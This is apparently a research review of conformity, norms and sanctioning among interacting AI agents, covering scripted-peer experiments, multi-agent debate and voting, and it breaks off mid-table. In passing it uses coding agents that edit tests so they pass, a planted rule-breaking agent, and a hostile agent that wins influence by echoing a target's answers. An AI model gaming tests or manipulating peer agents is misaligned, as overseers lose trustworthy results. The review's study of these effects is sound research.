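# Conformity and peer sanctioning in populations of interacting AI agents

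## Conformity, norms and sanctions among AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that acts over several steps, using tools or exchanging messages, rather than only answering a single prompt. Developers increasingly run agents in groups, for example to write parts of one program, check one another's answers or post to the same forum. A population is a set of agents that can see at least some of each other's choices, messages or work. An outlier, or deviant, is a member whose answer, goal or conduct differs from that of most of the group, whether or not it is mistaken. Researchers studying conformity and peer sanctioning want to know when a population gets an outlier to conform, when it silences an outlier that was right, and when it adopts the outlier's error or goal. Most of the vocabulary and many of the experimental designs come from the study of human groups.

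### How one agent influences another

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The calculation depends on the model's weights, which are numbers set during training, and on its context, which is all the text the model is currently processing, such as instructions, earlier messages, documents and tool output. In ordinary use the weights stay the same, but the context changes constantly, and other agents can add text to it.

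For example, five coding agents might maintain the payment software of an online shop. A test fails, and each agent must name the cause. Four answer that the network connection is too slow, and the fifth answers that the currency conversion contains a rounding error. The program that runs the team then copies all five answers into every agent's context and prompts them again. The fifth agent now computes its answer from the original error log plus four statements that the network is at fault, so the probability that it answers "network" can rise without any training. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) isolated this effect in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* by adding wrong replies to prompts that models had answered perfectly without them.

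Messages work the same way, except that they can carry reasons, requests or reproaches along with the answer. Shared files can influence agents long after they are written. Suppose one of the four agents writes in the project notes that the test fails because of the network and that colleagues can ignore the failure. An agent that starts work a week later, with no record of the discussion, reads the majority's diagnosis when it opens the notes. Clearing an agent's context ends the influence of a conversation, but not of a file the agent will open again. An agent that copies a shortcut from finished code in the surrounding files is also following its peers, even though they never addressed it.

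### Conformity, convention, norm, sanction

Conformity means changing one's answer or conduct towards that of the group because the group holds it. If four agents say a connection is slow, and a fifth reruns the test, measures the connection and finds that it is slow, the fifth agrees with the others but has not conformed. Agreement alone is therefore poor evidence of conformity, especially among AI agents, since copies of one model given the same log will often write the same thing without any contact.

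The standard division of conformity comes from a 1955 paper by the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard, *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*. It defines informational influence as "an influence to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality", and normative influence as influence to conform with another's positive expectations. The fifth coding agent's conformity is informational if it treats four matching reports as a sign that it misread the log, and normative if it gives way to fit in or to avoid disapproval. Researchers can use the distinction without settling whether a model can fear disapproval. They can hold the evidence constant, vary whether the prompt describes the answer as public or private, and check whether the answer changes, as Bellina and colleagues did.

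A convention is a shared choice that each member of a group keeps because the others keep it. The idea comes from the philosopher David Lewis. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) summarises his account of a convention as an arbitrary pattern of behaviour that solves a coordination problem. The coding team might write dates with the year first, but day first would work as well if all five agents used it. A widespread habit is not necessarily a convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of eating and sleeping, which everybody does but which are not conventions. An agent that breaks the date convention mostly makes trouble for itself, because its code no longer fits the rest, so the convention can hold without enforcement.

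A norm is a shared standard of conduct whose breach the group disapproves of or punishes. Unlike a convention, a norm can be tempting to break. Suppose the team has a norm against editing a test merely to make it pass. An agent that breaks it appears to finish its task sooner, but leaves the fault for others to find. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, name potential or actual punishment of deviants as a key difference between norms and conventions, although they model the two together. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri emphasizes expectations. On her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out, people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others both to follow it and to think that one ought to. The date format needs only the first expectation. A convention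 can become a norm, for instance once a reviewing agent starts to rebuke colleagues for writing the day first.

That rebuke is a sanction, meaning a penalty or reward that one agent gives another in response to its conduct. The reviewer could also reject the change, report the agent to the human in charge, or give a careful agent a higher rating. Some sanctions change what the agent can do next, by undoing its work or removing its access. A rebuke only adds text to the agent's context, and whether that changes its later conduct has to be tested.

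These definitions don't require a norm to be good. Ye and Zino give the example of binding girls' feet in China, which the Manchu government began trying to abolish in 1665. At the start of the twentieth century, the vast majority of women in northern rural counties had still undergone it. From the 1910s, the practice disappeared within about thirty years.

### Four cases

An outlier may be right or wrong, and either it or the group may shift toward the other. "Right" means correct for a factual question and, for conduct, consistent with the task and rules that the people responsible for the agents have set, regardless of what the other agents do.

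| | The outlier is wrong | The outlier is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The group moves the outlier** | Correction: the fifth agent drops a mistaken diagnosis, or stops editing tests | Silencing: the fifth agent drops the correct diagnosis |
| **The outlier moves the group** | Contagion: the team adopts the error, or starts editing tests too | Rescue: the team gives up its own mistake |

Silencing ends in a wrong consensus, in which every agent agrees on an incorrect answer. Contagion does too if the whole team adopts a factual error. Sometimes no agent changes its answer, and the team may then outvote the fifth agent, which keeps its answer.

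Adopting the majority's answer can both correct an agent's wrong answers and silence its right ones. Receptivity is the share of initially wrong answers that an agent corrects when its peers assert the right one. Resistance is the share of initially correct answers that it keeps when its peers assert a wrong one. An agent that always adopts the majority's answer has perfect receptivity and no resistance, while an agent that ignores its peers has the opposite profile. To do well on both measures, an agent needs some indication of whether its peers are right, and the number of peers who agree does not provide one.

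How much harm conformity does depends on how often majorities are right. Suppose five agents answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with probability *p* of being correct. The chance that exactly one is wrong is 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*), and the chance that exactly one is right is 5*p*(1 − *p*)⁴. The ratio of the first to the second is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³. When *p* is 0.8, the ratio is 64, so a rule that a lone outlier must always give way corrects 64 errors for every correct answer it overturns. On a misleading question, where *p* is 0.4, the same rule overturns more than three correct answers for every error it corrects. The assumption of independence is generous, because agents built on the same model tend to share their mistakes, and four copies that misread a log in the same way are hardly better evidence than one.

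### The human experiments behind the research

*Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) reports the best-known measurement of conformity. The psychologist Solomon Asch seated one real subject in a group of seven to nine students, where all the others were his accomplices, and asked each in turn which of three lines matched a fourth. On 12 of 18 trials the accomplices unanimously gave the same wrong answer. People judging such lines alone err less than 1 per cent of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the group's error in 36.8 per cent of their answers, though about a quarter of them never did. Subjects erred 3.6 per cent of the time against one opponent, 13.6 per cent against two and 31.8 per cent against three. Larger majorities, up to fifteen, added little. With one truthful partner, subjects made a quarter as many errors as they did against a unanimous majority.

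The result has been replicated, with somewhat lower error rates. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, found an error rate of 33 per cent in Bern, and 25 per cent when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications that averaged 25 per cent. At each of these rates, most answers went against the group.

Asch's interviews found both kinds of conformity. Some subjects quickly decided that the rest of the group must be right, while others thought their disagreement showed a defect in themselves that they had to hide. Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the two by repeating the task with and without anonymity. Over 24 misleading trials, subjects made an average of 7.08 errors in the group's direction when face to face, and 5.92 when they answered by push-button behind partitions. The drop may be modest because many subjects did not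 realise that they were anonymous. Promising theatre tickets to the most accurate groups had a larger effect but in the opposite direction, raising errors in the anonymous setting to 12.47. Subjects who wrote down their own judgment on paper before seeing the others' averaged fewer than three errors.

Asch's accomplices could not be persuaded, so his design could not test whether an outlier can move a group. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, using a convention rather than a question of fact. They divided 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired members at random, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added accomplices who pushed a different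 name throughout. These accomplices were the human counterpart of committed agents, which keep the same choice whatever their peers do.

Committed minorities of up to 21 per cent failed, with only 6 per cent of the other members, on average, using the new name by the last round. All the minorities of 25 per cent or more won over most of the rest, and in one pair of groups the minority that succeeded had just one more member than the one that failed. The tipping point is the share of committed members above which the rest of the population switches. It can lie well below half because of the way members learn. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to their data, each person picks the name they expect to bring the best reward, based on roughly their last dozen encounters. Someone who happens to have met many committed members lately switches, and others then meet one more user of the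 new name. Shorter memories lower the tipping point. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be a universal value, though people who quote the number tend to leave this out.

Unlike the players in that game, who wanted to match one another, players in a public goods game have a reason not to cooperate, so sanctions become relevant. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) gave each member of a four-person group 20 tokens per round to keep or contribute to a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member. If all contribute everything, each earns 32. A free rider among three full contributors earns 44, and if everyone keeps everything, each earns 20.

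In one condition, players could then see the individual contributions and buy punishment points, each of which took 10 per cent off the target's earnings for the round. Two points cost the buyer two tokens. If each of the three contributors in the example bought two, the free rider's earnings would fall from 44 tokens to 17.6. People bought points even in the last round and among strangers, when a purely selfish player never would, and contributions rose. With new groups every round, the average contribution rose from 3.7 tokens without punishment to 11.5 with it. In groups that stayed together, it rose from 7.5 to 17.0, and by the final round 82.5 per cent of players contributed everything.

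Players punished a group member more heavily the further that member's contribution fell below the average of the rest of the group. This standard depends on what others contribute, which fits the theoretical result that punishment can sustain almost any norm, including wasteful ones.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Much of the work on AI agents reuses these designs and shares their limits. With scripted peers, whose messages the experimenters write in advance, researchers can change one thing at a time, such as the number of opponents, and so show what causes a single agent to give way. Because scripted peers never change their positions in response to the agent, these experiments cover correction and silencing but not contagion or rescue.

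All four outcomes can occur in debates between live agents, and researchers can count how often each occurs when the questions have known answers. It is harder to tell why an agent changed its answer. It may have responded to a good argument, followed the majority, or simply done better on a second attempt. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only by comparing the debates with runs without peers or without arguments.

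Mathematical models show what a stated rule of behaviour implies, often for groups far larger than anyone could test. Simulated populations of language models help to show whether actual agents follow the rule, but the results hold for the models and prompts that the researchers used. In many of these simulations, agents have to agree on an arbitrary name, where no answer is wrong, so the results are much more relevant to conventions than to the correction of errors.

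Experimenters can test whether misconduct spreads by planting a rule-breaking agent in one population and comparing it with an otherwise identical population. They can attribute differences between the two to the planted agent, but they cannot tell how often such an agent would appear without being planted. Sanctioning games have known payoffs, so researchers can calculate what a selfish player would do and measure how far agents depart from it. However, these games present punishment as an explicit option, and an agent that fines a free rider when offered the choice may never consider reporting another agent during a coding task.

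Observing deployed agents is the only way to see what happens outside experiments, but it provides the weakest evidence about causes. If two agents on a forum start to write alike, they may have influenced each other, but they may also run on the same model, have read the same news, or have owners who told them what to post.

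## Experiments on one agent facing scripted peers

The simplest way to measure conformity in a language model is to ask it a question, then repeat the question with a list of answers supposedly given by other participants, and check whether the model changes its answer. These participants are scripted peers. The experimenters write their answers and can make them right or wrong, unanimous or split.

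In a typical prompt, from *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026), the model sees a question with four options and replies attributed to four other AI assistants ("The answer is A", "I believe it is A" and so on), and must answer with a single letter. The questions are divided by whether the model answered them correctly in the solitary round. The peers give a wrong answer to those it got right, which measures resistance, and the right answer to those it got wrong, which measures receptivity. Both sets are needed because an experiment with only wrong peers cannot distinguish an agent that weighs its peers' answers well from one that ignores them.

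Designs differ in whether the model sees its own first answer. Hussain and Nielbo leave it out of the second prompt, so a "changed" answer is a difference between two separate runs. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, keep it in the conversation, so the model can see when a new answer would contradict it. This setup is closer to a team of agents exchanging drafts.

### The first systematic tests

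Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) were one of two groups that developed this design at about the same time. *Conformity in Large Language Models* tested four small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered last in a dialogue of up to ten participants, after all the others had chosen the same answer. Every model conformed to some degree, on both factual questions and political opinions, and generally more in larger groups. When the others gave assorted wrong answers instead of a unanimous one, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B barely fell, so the dialogue format alone did not explain the conformity. Models conformed more often on questions where they had initially been less confident. Llama 3 8B also conformed more in subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects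 of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

Zhu and colleagues also found that when the model conformed on one question about neural networks, the part of the prompt it weighted most was the repeated answer, not the number of participants. Replacing the list of replies with one sentence stating that all previous participants had chosen that answer reduced conformity considerably. A purely social account does not easily explain this, since both prompts report the same majority and only the repetition differs.

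Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, built a benchmark called BenchForm from 3,299 questions, mostly reasoning problems, and ran eleven models on it, including GPT-4o. Their main addition was to show the model how its peers had answered in earlier rounds. In the basic conditions, which have no earlier rounds, the model answers alone, after six peers who are all right, or after six who are all wrong. In the "Trust" condition, the peers were right in earlier rounds and are wrong on the current question. In the "Doubt" condition, they were wrong before and are now right. Averaged over the largest model from each of five series, 23.5 per cent of originally correct answers became wrong when the peers were wrong and no earlier rounds were shown. The figure was 31.3 per cent under Trust and 47.2 per cent under Doubt.

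The Doubt figure measures how often the model abandoned the correct answer it had given alone after its peers gave the same answer. Weng and colleagues count this as conformity, but it is closer to the opposite. For Llama 3 70B the rate was 69.9 per cent, compared with 14.7 per cent when peers without a history gave wrong answers. A model can apparently abandon a correct answer because peers with a bad record endorse it.

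They also asked two models to explain answers that the peers had led them to change. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260. An agent's own explanation is therefore poor evidence of whether it gave in to the group.

### How often a wrong majority wins

Hussain and Nielbo ran a much larger experiment, with 23 open-weight models of 14 to 70 billion parameters and more than a million graded responses. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8 per cent of their correct answers on MMLU, 54.8 per cent on GPQA (a set of hard science questions) and 71.0 per cent on SimpleQA (which asks for short facts without offering options). In 84 to 89 per cent of these cases, the models switched to the peers' answer. If the peers had merely confused the models, only about a third of the multiple-choice errors would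 have matched the peers' answer, because each question has three wrong options.

These are averages over very different models. On MMLU the rate ran from 1.8 per cent for Yi-1.5 34B to 83.7 per cent for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. What the peers said mattered as well:

| Peers' replies | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong peer | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong peers, one correct | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
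| Four wrong, plain statements | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong, each "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, each with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

*Percentage of correct answers that switched to the peers' wrong answer, averaged over 23 models (Hussain and Nielbo).*

Replacing one of the four wrong peers with a correct one lowered the conformity rate on all three datasets, much as a truthful partner helped Asch's subjects. When peers said they were certain, conformity fell in at least 21 of the 23 models on every dataset. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that confident phrasing ("Sure thing it's Kings") raised conformity above neutral phrasing in all their models. The two studies differ in wording as well as in the size and age of their models, and Hussain and Nielbo tried only one template per condition, so their result is not enough to conclude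 that agents in general conform less to confident peers.

The small effect of reasons is even less informative, because the only reason given was that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", which could be said of any answer to any question. Adding this reason raised conformity in only 14 of the 23 models on MMLU and 12 on GPQA. Debate experiments are better suited to testing whether a real argument persuades an agent.

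One objection to the headline figures is that some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no reason to defend. This is a serious concern on GPQA, where average accuracy was 36.9 per cent. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so *k* is about 0.16. Guesses would then supply 21 of every 37 correct answers, or 57 per cent. The same calculation gives about 12 per cent on MMLU.

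Hussain and Nielbo therefore repeated the analysis using only answers that a model had also kept when a single peer gave a wrong answer. Four wrong peers still reversed 14.7 per cent of these on MMLU and 34.4 per cent on GPQA. Among the answers that the filter removed, the rates were 73.4 and 84.0 per cent. Guessing therefore inflates the original figures but does not account for them fully. If anything, the filter is too strict, since it also removes answers that a model knew but gave up easily.

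Models conformed more on MMLU subjects where average accuracy was lower (correlation −0.92). On SimpleQA, peers overturned 77.5 per cent of correct answers that were numbers, compared with 59.8 per cent of those that named a person. Hussain and Nielbo argue that models give way when they cannot check an answer, and that a remembered number gives them very little to check.

Bellina and colleagues asked questions about pictures, which let them set the difficulty directly. Twelve open-weight models had to say which of two lines, coloured squares or boxes of dots matched a reference. The experimenters tested each model only on images it got right with certainty when alone. When shown up to ten wrong replies, some models gave the wrong answer almost every time. In a few of the larger models, conformity levelled off after three or four wrong replies, as it does in people. In Qwen2.5 32B, the model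 they studied most closely, conformity rose with the similarity of the two colours (rank correlation 0.97). It fell markedly when one reply in five was correct, and nearly disappeared when half were.

Unlike Zhu and colleagues, Bellina and colleagues found that a model's confidence in the right answer made no consistent difference once they took difficulty into account. This may be because they had already excluded every image on which a model was unsure, so they could compare only degrees of certainty.

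### Resistance at the price of receptivity

Hussain and Nielbo tested five ways of getting the agent to think for itself, four of them adapted from the two earlier papers, and scored each on resistance and receptivity. "Devil's Advocate" has one peer give a different wrong answer. "Question Distillation" tells the model to focus on the question and ignore how the others framed their answers. "Empowered Persona" describes the model as a confident, independent expert. "Reflection" asks it to reconsider the question on its merits before answering. Their own addition, "Anchored Reconsideration", tells it to change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason the peers are right. All five require the model to answer immediately, while a sixth method lets it work through the question step by step first.

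| Method | Resistance, MMLU | Receptivity, MMLU | Resistance, GPQA | Receptivity, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | −5.8 | +3.9 | −5.4 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 | +4.7 | −10.0 |

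*Change in percentage points against the same prompt without a remedy (Hussain and Nielbo).*

On these two datasets, each of the five immediate-answer remedies reduced receptivity more than it increased resistance. On a plot of the two measures, the five remedies and the plain prompt fall close to a downward-sloping line, which accounts for 80 to 90 per cent of the variation on each dataset. The slope is also downward within almost every individual model, so the trend does not come from averaging over different models.

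An agent can't tell from the exchange alone whether the majority is right, so an instruction to stand firm makes it harder to sway whether its peers are right or wrong. Even Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo wrote to avoid this problem, gives the agent no new way to tell the two cases apart.

On the MMLU figures, Reflection preserves about 8 of every 100 correct answers that a wrong group challenges, but loses about 15 of every 100 corrections that a right group offers. It therefore improves accuracy only if the agent is alone and right nearly twice as often as it is alone and wrong. In the earlier example of five independent agents, a lone outlier was wrong 64 times as often as it was right, so Reflection would lower accuracy there. It makes more sense where someone may have planted the agents that form the majority.

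This result applies to the remedies as Hussain and Nielbo implemented them, which sometimes differed considerably from the originals. Zhu and colleagues' Question Distillation removed the repeated replies from the prompt, whereas Hussain and Nielbo left them in and added an instruction. Weng and colleagues had models reflect after a first answer, not before it as in Hussain and Nielbo's version. Reflecting afterwards helped Llama 3 70B a great deal, but Qwen2 72B followed previously reliable peers into error more often, in 45.0 per cent of cases instead of 30.5. Still, the same drawback had already appeared in BenchForm, where the persona prompts that made both models more independent also made them adopt fewer correct answers from their peers.

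Devil's Advocate fared worst. It clearly reduced conformity in two of the four models Zhu and colleagues tested, but it lowered resistance in 14 of the 23 models Hussain and Nielbo tested on MMLU. A correct dissenter helped on every dataset. Disagreement seems to help an agent little unless someone gives the right answer.

Unlike the other methods, reasoning first raised both resistance and receptivity, but only on part of MMLU. Hussain and Nielbo divided its subjects into 20 where one can usually work the answer out, such as mathematics, physics and accounting, and 37 that mainly test recall. On the first group, reasoning raised resistance from 70.7 to 77.9 per cent and receptivity from 62.9 to 72.5 per cent. On the recall subjects it changed neither significantly. Unlike an instruction to be firm, a derivation gives the agent evidence that does not come from its peers and that is more likely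 to support a right answer than a wrong one. This helps only if the derivation succeeds. Many GPQA questions also allow a derivation, but these models seldom completed one, and there reasoning raised resistance but lowered receptivity, as the other methods did.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the overall pattern, which would normally be a reason for suspicion, but a rater who knew nothing about the study sorted 56 of the 57 subjects the same way. A problem that is harder to dismiss is that the receptivity pool consists of questions a model missed when it had to answer immediately. With time to reason, the model would have solved some of them without peers, and the experiment has no condition that measures how many. The rise in receptivity may therefore come from better solving, with no improvement in how the agents used their peers. This distinction matters for a claim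 about social influence, though hardly for someone building a system.

Qu and colleagues conclude, more pessimistically, that wrong peers mislead models more than right peers correct them. They tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, each facing six peers. The models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their correct answers when the peers were mixed and 62.9 per cent when the peers were unanimously wrong. The share of errors they corrected rose only from 32.7 per cent with mixed peers to 51.5 per cent with unanimously right ones. But three of the mixed peers already gave the right answer, and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so unanimously right peers had less to add. Pooling the results also hides large differences between models. Qwen2.5 7B nearly always followed a unanimous group, whether it was wrong (95.5 per cent) or right (98.2 per cent), while Gemma 2 9B seldom did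 in either case.

The larger models that Hussain and Nielbo tested on MMLU were easier to correct than to mislead. They switched to the right answer on 59.6 per cent of the questions they had missed, and abandoned it on 22.8 per cent of those they had got right. The asymmetry that Qu and colleagues found is therefore not a general property of language models.

### Approval, identity and reputation

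When a question has a right answer, following the group may be a reasonable use of evidence. Bellina and colleagues looked for normative conformity by comparing public with private answers, using 100 differently worded pairs of prompts. Most of the twelve models conformed more when their answers were public.

*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues, 2026) tests conformity on a question with no factual answer. The prompt casts the model as one of 20 people voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. It assigns the model a private preference for one fruit and reports that some colleagues prefer the other. When four colleagues preferred the other fruit, four of six models switched more often in a named ballot than in a secret one. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot, but it conformed much more once the prompt added that the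 vote would count in its performance review. For comparison, another version of the prompt said that the colleagues had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting, which makes their opinions better evidence, and five of the six models then conformed more.

The models therefore respond to cues about approval as well as cues about knowledge, but it is less clear why. The prompt had assigned them their preference, the choice of fruit had no consequences, and a sentence about a performance review may mostly indicate how the character in the scenario should behave. Bito and colleagues also compared the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B and found that the two kinds of cue shifted them in different directions through roughly the first 25 layers. This is weak evidence for two mechanisms, because any two different sentences produce different activations.

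Conformity also depends on how the peers are labelled, even when the labels are meaningless. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told twelve open-weight models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and showed them seven peers who agreed on a wrong answer. Without any labels, the models adopted that answer in 13.3 per cent of trials. The rate rose to 16.4 per cent when the peers were also Blue and fell to 4.2 per cent when they were Green. Labelling the peers as AI assistants like the model itself had a similar effect to giving them the same colour (17.4 per cent), while a human majority had about as much influence as an unlabelled one.

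Bellina and colleagues had found that models gave less weight to "chatbots" than to scientists or judges, which seems to suggest the opposite. But they did not remind the model in their prompt that it was also an AI system.

In Soffer and colleagues' most surprising result, a correct peer from another group made models more likely to answer wrongly. Averaged over the colour, AI-or-human and model-family labels, models adopted the wrong answer of a majority from their own group in 16.7 per cent of trials. Adding a correct peer from the same group made no difference, but adding one from the other group raised the figure to 21.4 per cent. Dissenters did help in the experiments of Bellina and colleagues and of Hussain and Nielbo, where they carried no group labels. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to an unlabelled majority, to 6.7 per cent, and most of the identity effects then became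 too small to distinguish from chance.

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models are swayed more by peers that have agreed with them before. Its benchmark, KAIROS, simulates quiz contests in which the prompt shows how each peer answered earlier questions. The experiment varied how often those answers matched the model's own, from never to always. When peers offered the right answer, Qwen2.5 14B corrected 67.1 per cent of its errors if they had never agreed with it before and 72.5 per cent if they always had. When peers offered an implausible wrong answer, its resistance fell from 73.6 to 51.2 per cent. Past agreement therefore increased the peers' ability to mislead this model much more than their ability to help it. Since the history records agreement and not accuracy, a hostile agent could presumably gain this influence just by repeating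 its target's answers for a few rounds.

Song and colleagues also tried to reduce this weakness through training. Fine-tuning five small models to reproduce the correct answers had the familiar drawback: the share of errors they corrected rose by 6.6 points, but resistance fell by 16. Reinforcement learning, which let the models reason freely and rewarded correct final answers, worked better. It kept resistance within about a point of the original level and still improved error correction. Training may therefore help where a change of wording cannot, but even the best training set-up left the models less accurate among peers, averaging 60.7 per cent compared with 65.6 per cent alone.

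### Does conformity fall with model size?

Weng and colleagues found that larger models were more independent. Wrong peers without a history overturned 95.3 per cent of Qwen2 7B's correct answers, but 28.9 per cent of Qwen2 72B's. For Llama 3, the figure fell from 61.1 per cent at 8 billion parameters to 14.7 per cent at 70 billion. In KAIROS, the average resistance of Qwen2.5 models rose from 67 per cent at 3 billion parameters to 74 per cent at 14 billion. Hussain and Nielbo, however, found no relation between size and conformity on any of their datasets; on MMLU, the correlation was 0.01.

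These findings probably differ because the studies compared different sets of models. Weng and colleagues and Song and colleagues compared models within a family, where the larger version has had similar training and usually knows more. Hussain and Nielbo compared models from 19 families, released over about three years, and size is a poor guide to knowledge in such a varied group. In their data, more accurate models did conform less on the two multiple-choice sets (the correlation between accuracy and conformity was −0.64 on MMLU). Most likely, knowledge makes an agent less prone to conform on factual questions, and size helps to the extent that larger models know more.

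A more independent model does not necessarily have better judgment, because it may also reject correct answers. In BenchForm, the larger Qwen2 model also adopted correct answers from its peers less often than the small one, at 56.1 per cent against 98.7 per cent, and Llama 3 shows the same pattern. Among the models Hussain and Nielbo tested, the more accurate ones were also more resistant to wrong answers from peers and less receptive to correct ones.

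If large models resist conformity because they know more, they should lose that advantage on matters of taste, where no answer is correct. In Bito and colleagues' fruit vote, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 followed its colleagues every time in a named ballot. The 8-billion-parameter version showed no tendency to conform there, even when the vote counted in its performance review or the colleagues had seen the room. A larger model may be better at recognizing what a social scenario calls for, and may go along with the group when it has no fact to set against it. That would explain why size appears to reduce conformity on factual questions and increase it on matters of taste.

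But this comparison covers only one pair of models and one question about fruit, and other results don't fully agree with it. GPT-5.1, a much more capable model than either Llama, barely reacted to the named ballot. Llama 3.1 8B did conform more when the prompt showed that others had backed the speaker in earlier meetings, and Zhu and colleagues found that the closely related Llama 3 8B followed majorities on political opinions. To settle the matter, someone would have to ask the same families of models both factual questions and questions of taste, in otherwise identical prompts.

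### Frontier models and more realistic peers

Most of the models in these experiments are open-weight and well behind the current frontier. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent closed models, including versions of GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4. To measure which words each model preferred and how strongly, they had it fill in the blank in a sentence 100 times, for example in a sentence saying that the soup at a plain roadside café was surprisingly ____. They then asked the model to choose between two words, listed with two filler options. It answered first on its own, and then after up to ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

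All six models conformed, but how much depended on the words. When a model sometimes used both words itself, ten participants raised its rate of choosing the less favoured one by 49 percentage points on average. The increase was 30 points for a word that the model had never used but that was close in meaning to its favourite, and zero for a word that changed the meaning of the sentence. For pairs in which the model sometimes used both words, the increase ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, ten participants had almost no more effect than five.

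This is reassuring about obvious errors on easy questions, but it does not cover the more dangerous case, where a frontier model faces a problem at the limit of its ability and the wrong answer is plausible. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou suggest that someone could mislead a model through a series of small, plausible steps, but they did not test this.

Scripted peers are also a limited guide to real ones because their errors may be less plausible. On the multiple-choice sets, Hussain and Nielbo picked the peers' wrong answer more or less at random. Real agents tend to make tempting mistakes, often the same ones. In KAIROS, resistance was about eight points lower when peers chose the wrong option the model found most likely than when they chose the one it found least likely. Random errors may therefore understate how persuasive a group of real agents would be when it is wrong.

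Other features of the design could bias the results in either direction. In most of these experiments, the peers speak once and give no reasons, and the model cannot question them, persuade them or look anything up. By contrast, a coding agent whose peers all blame the network for a failed test can rerun the test. Hussain and Nielbo expect that a search or a tool call would raise both resistance and receptivity, even on questions where reasoning does not raise both, because the result does not depend on the model completing a derivation, but they have not yet tested this.

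## Experiments on agents that debate a question

In multi-agent debate, agents respond to other live agents instead of scripted peers. Du and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in 2023, and *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) gives a short formal description of it. Several agents, often copies of one model, answer a question independently and explain their reasoning. Each agent then reads all the answers and revises its own. After one or more rounds of revision, the agents vote, and the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

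Early reports on debate were favourable. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites experiments in which debate did better than self-correction, where a model reviews its own answer. Later results in *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025) were mixed. When two models exchanged feedback once, both became more accurate than they had been alone in 19 of 21 settings, but both did better than after reflecting on their own answers in only 9.

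Debate might raise accuracy just by producing several answers and giving each agent a second attempt. To test whether the exchange itself helps, researchers have to compare debate with a vote among agents that never communicate.

### The voting baseline

If five independent agents each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. The majority is therefore right 68 per cent of the time when each agent is right 60 per cent of the time, but only 32 per cent of the time when each is right 40 per cent of the time.

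Correlated errors remove much of the gain from voting. Suppose each agent gets 80 per cent right on the two-thirds of questions that are straightforward, but only 20 per cent right on the rest, which are misleading. Average accuracy is still 60 per cent, but a majority vote of five agents now reaches only 65 per cent. Adding agents hardly helps, because larger groups are wrong more often on the misleading questions. A majority of 101 fully independent agents with the same average accuracy would be right about 98 per cent of the time, but here no group could exceed 67 per cent.

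Language models share many of their errors. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) cites a study by Kohli, *Nine judges, two effective votes*, whose title suggests that nine judges were worth only two independent votes. Mixing models is one remedy. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that voting among different small models, without any debate, raised weak groups 10 to 20 points above their best member.

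When a question has more than two options, the right answer can win the vote even if each agent picks it less than half the time, as long as no wrong answer is more popular. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, prove that the vote becomes almost certain to pick the right answer as the group grows. This guarantee requires more than *K*/Δ² agents, where *K* is the number of options and Δ is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. With four options and a lead of 20 percentage points, that is more than 100 agents, so they derive a separate result for groups of realistic size.

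### Debate against voting

Choi, Zhu and Li also compared the two methods in practice, using five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks that included arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
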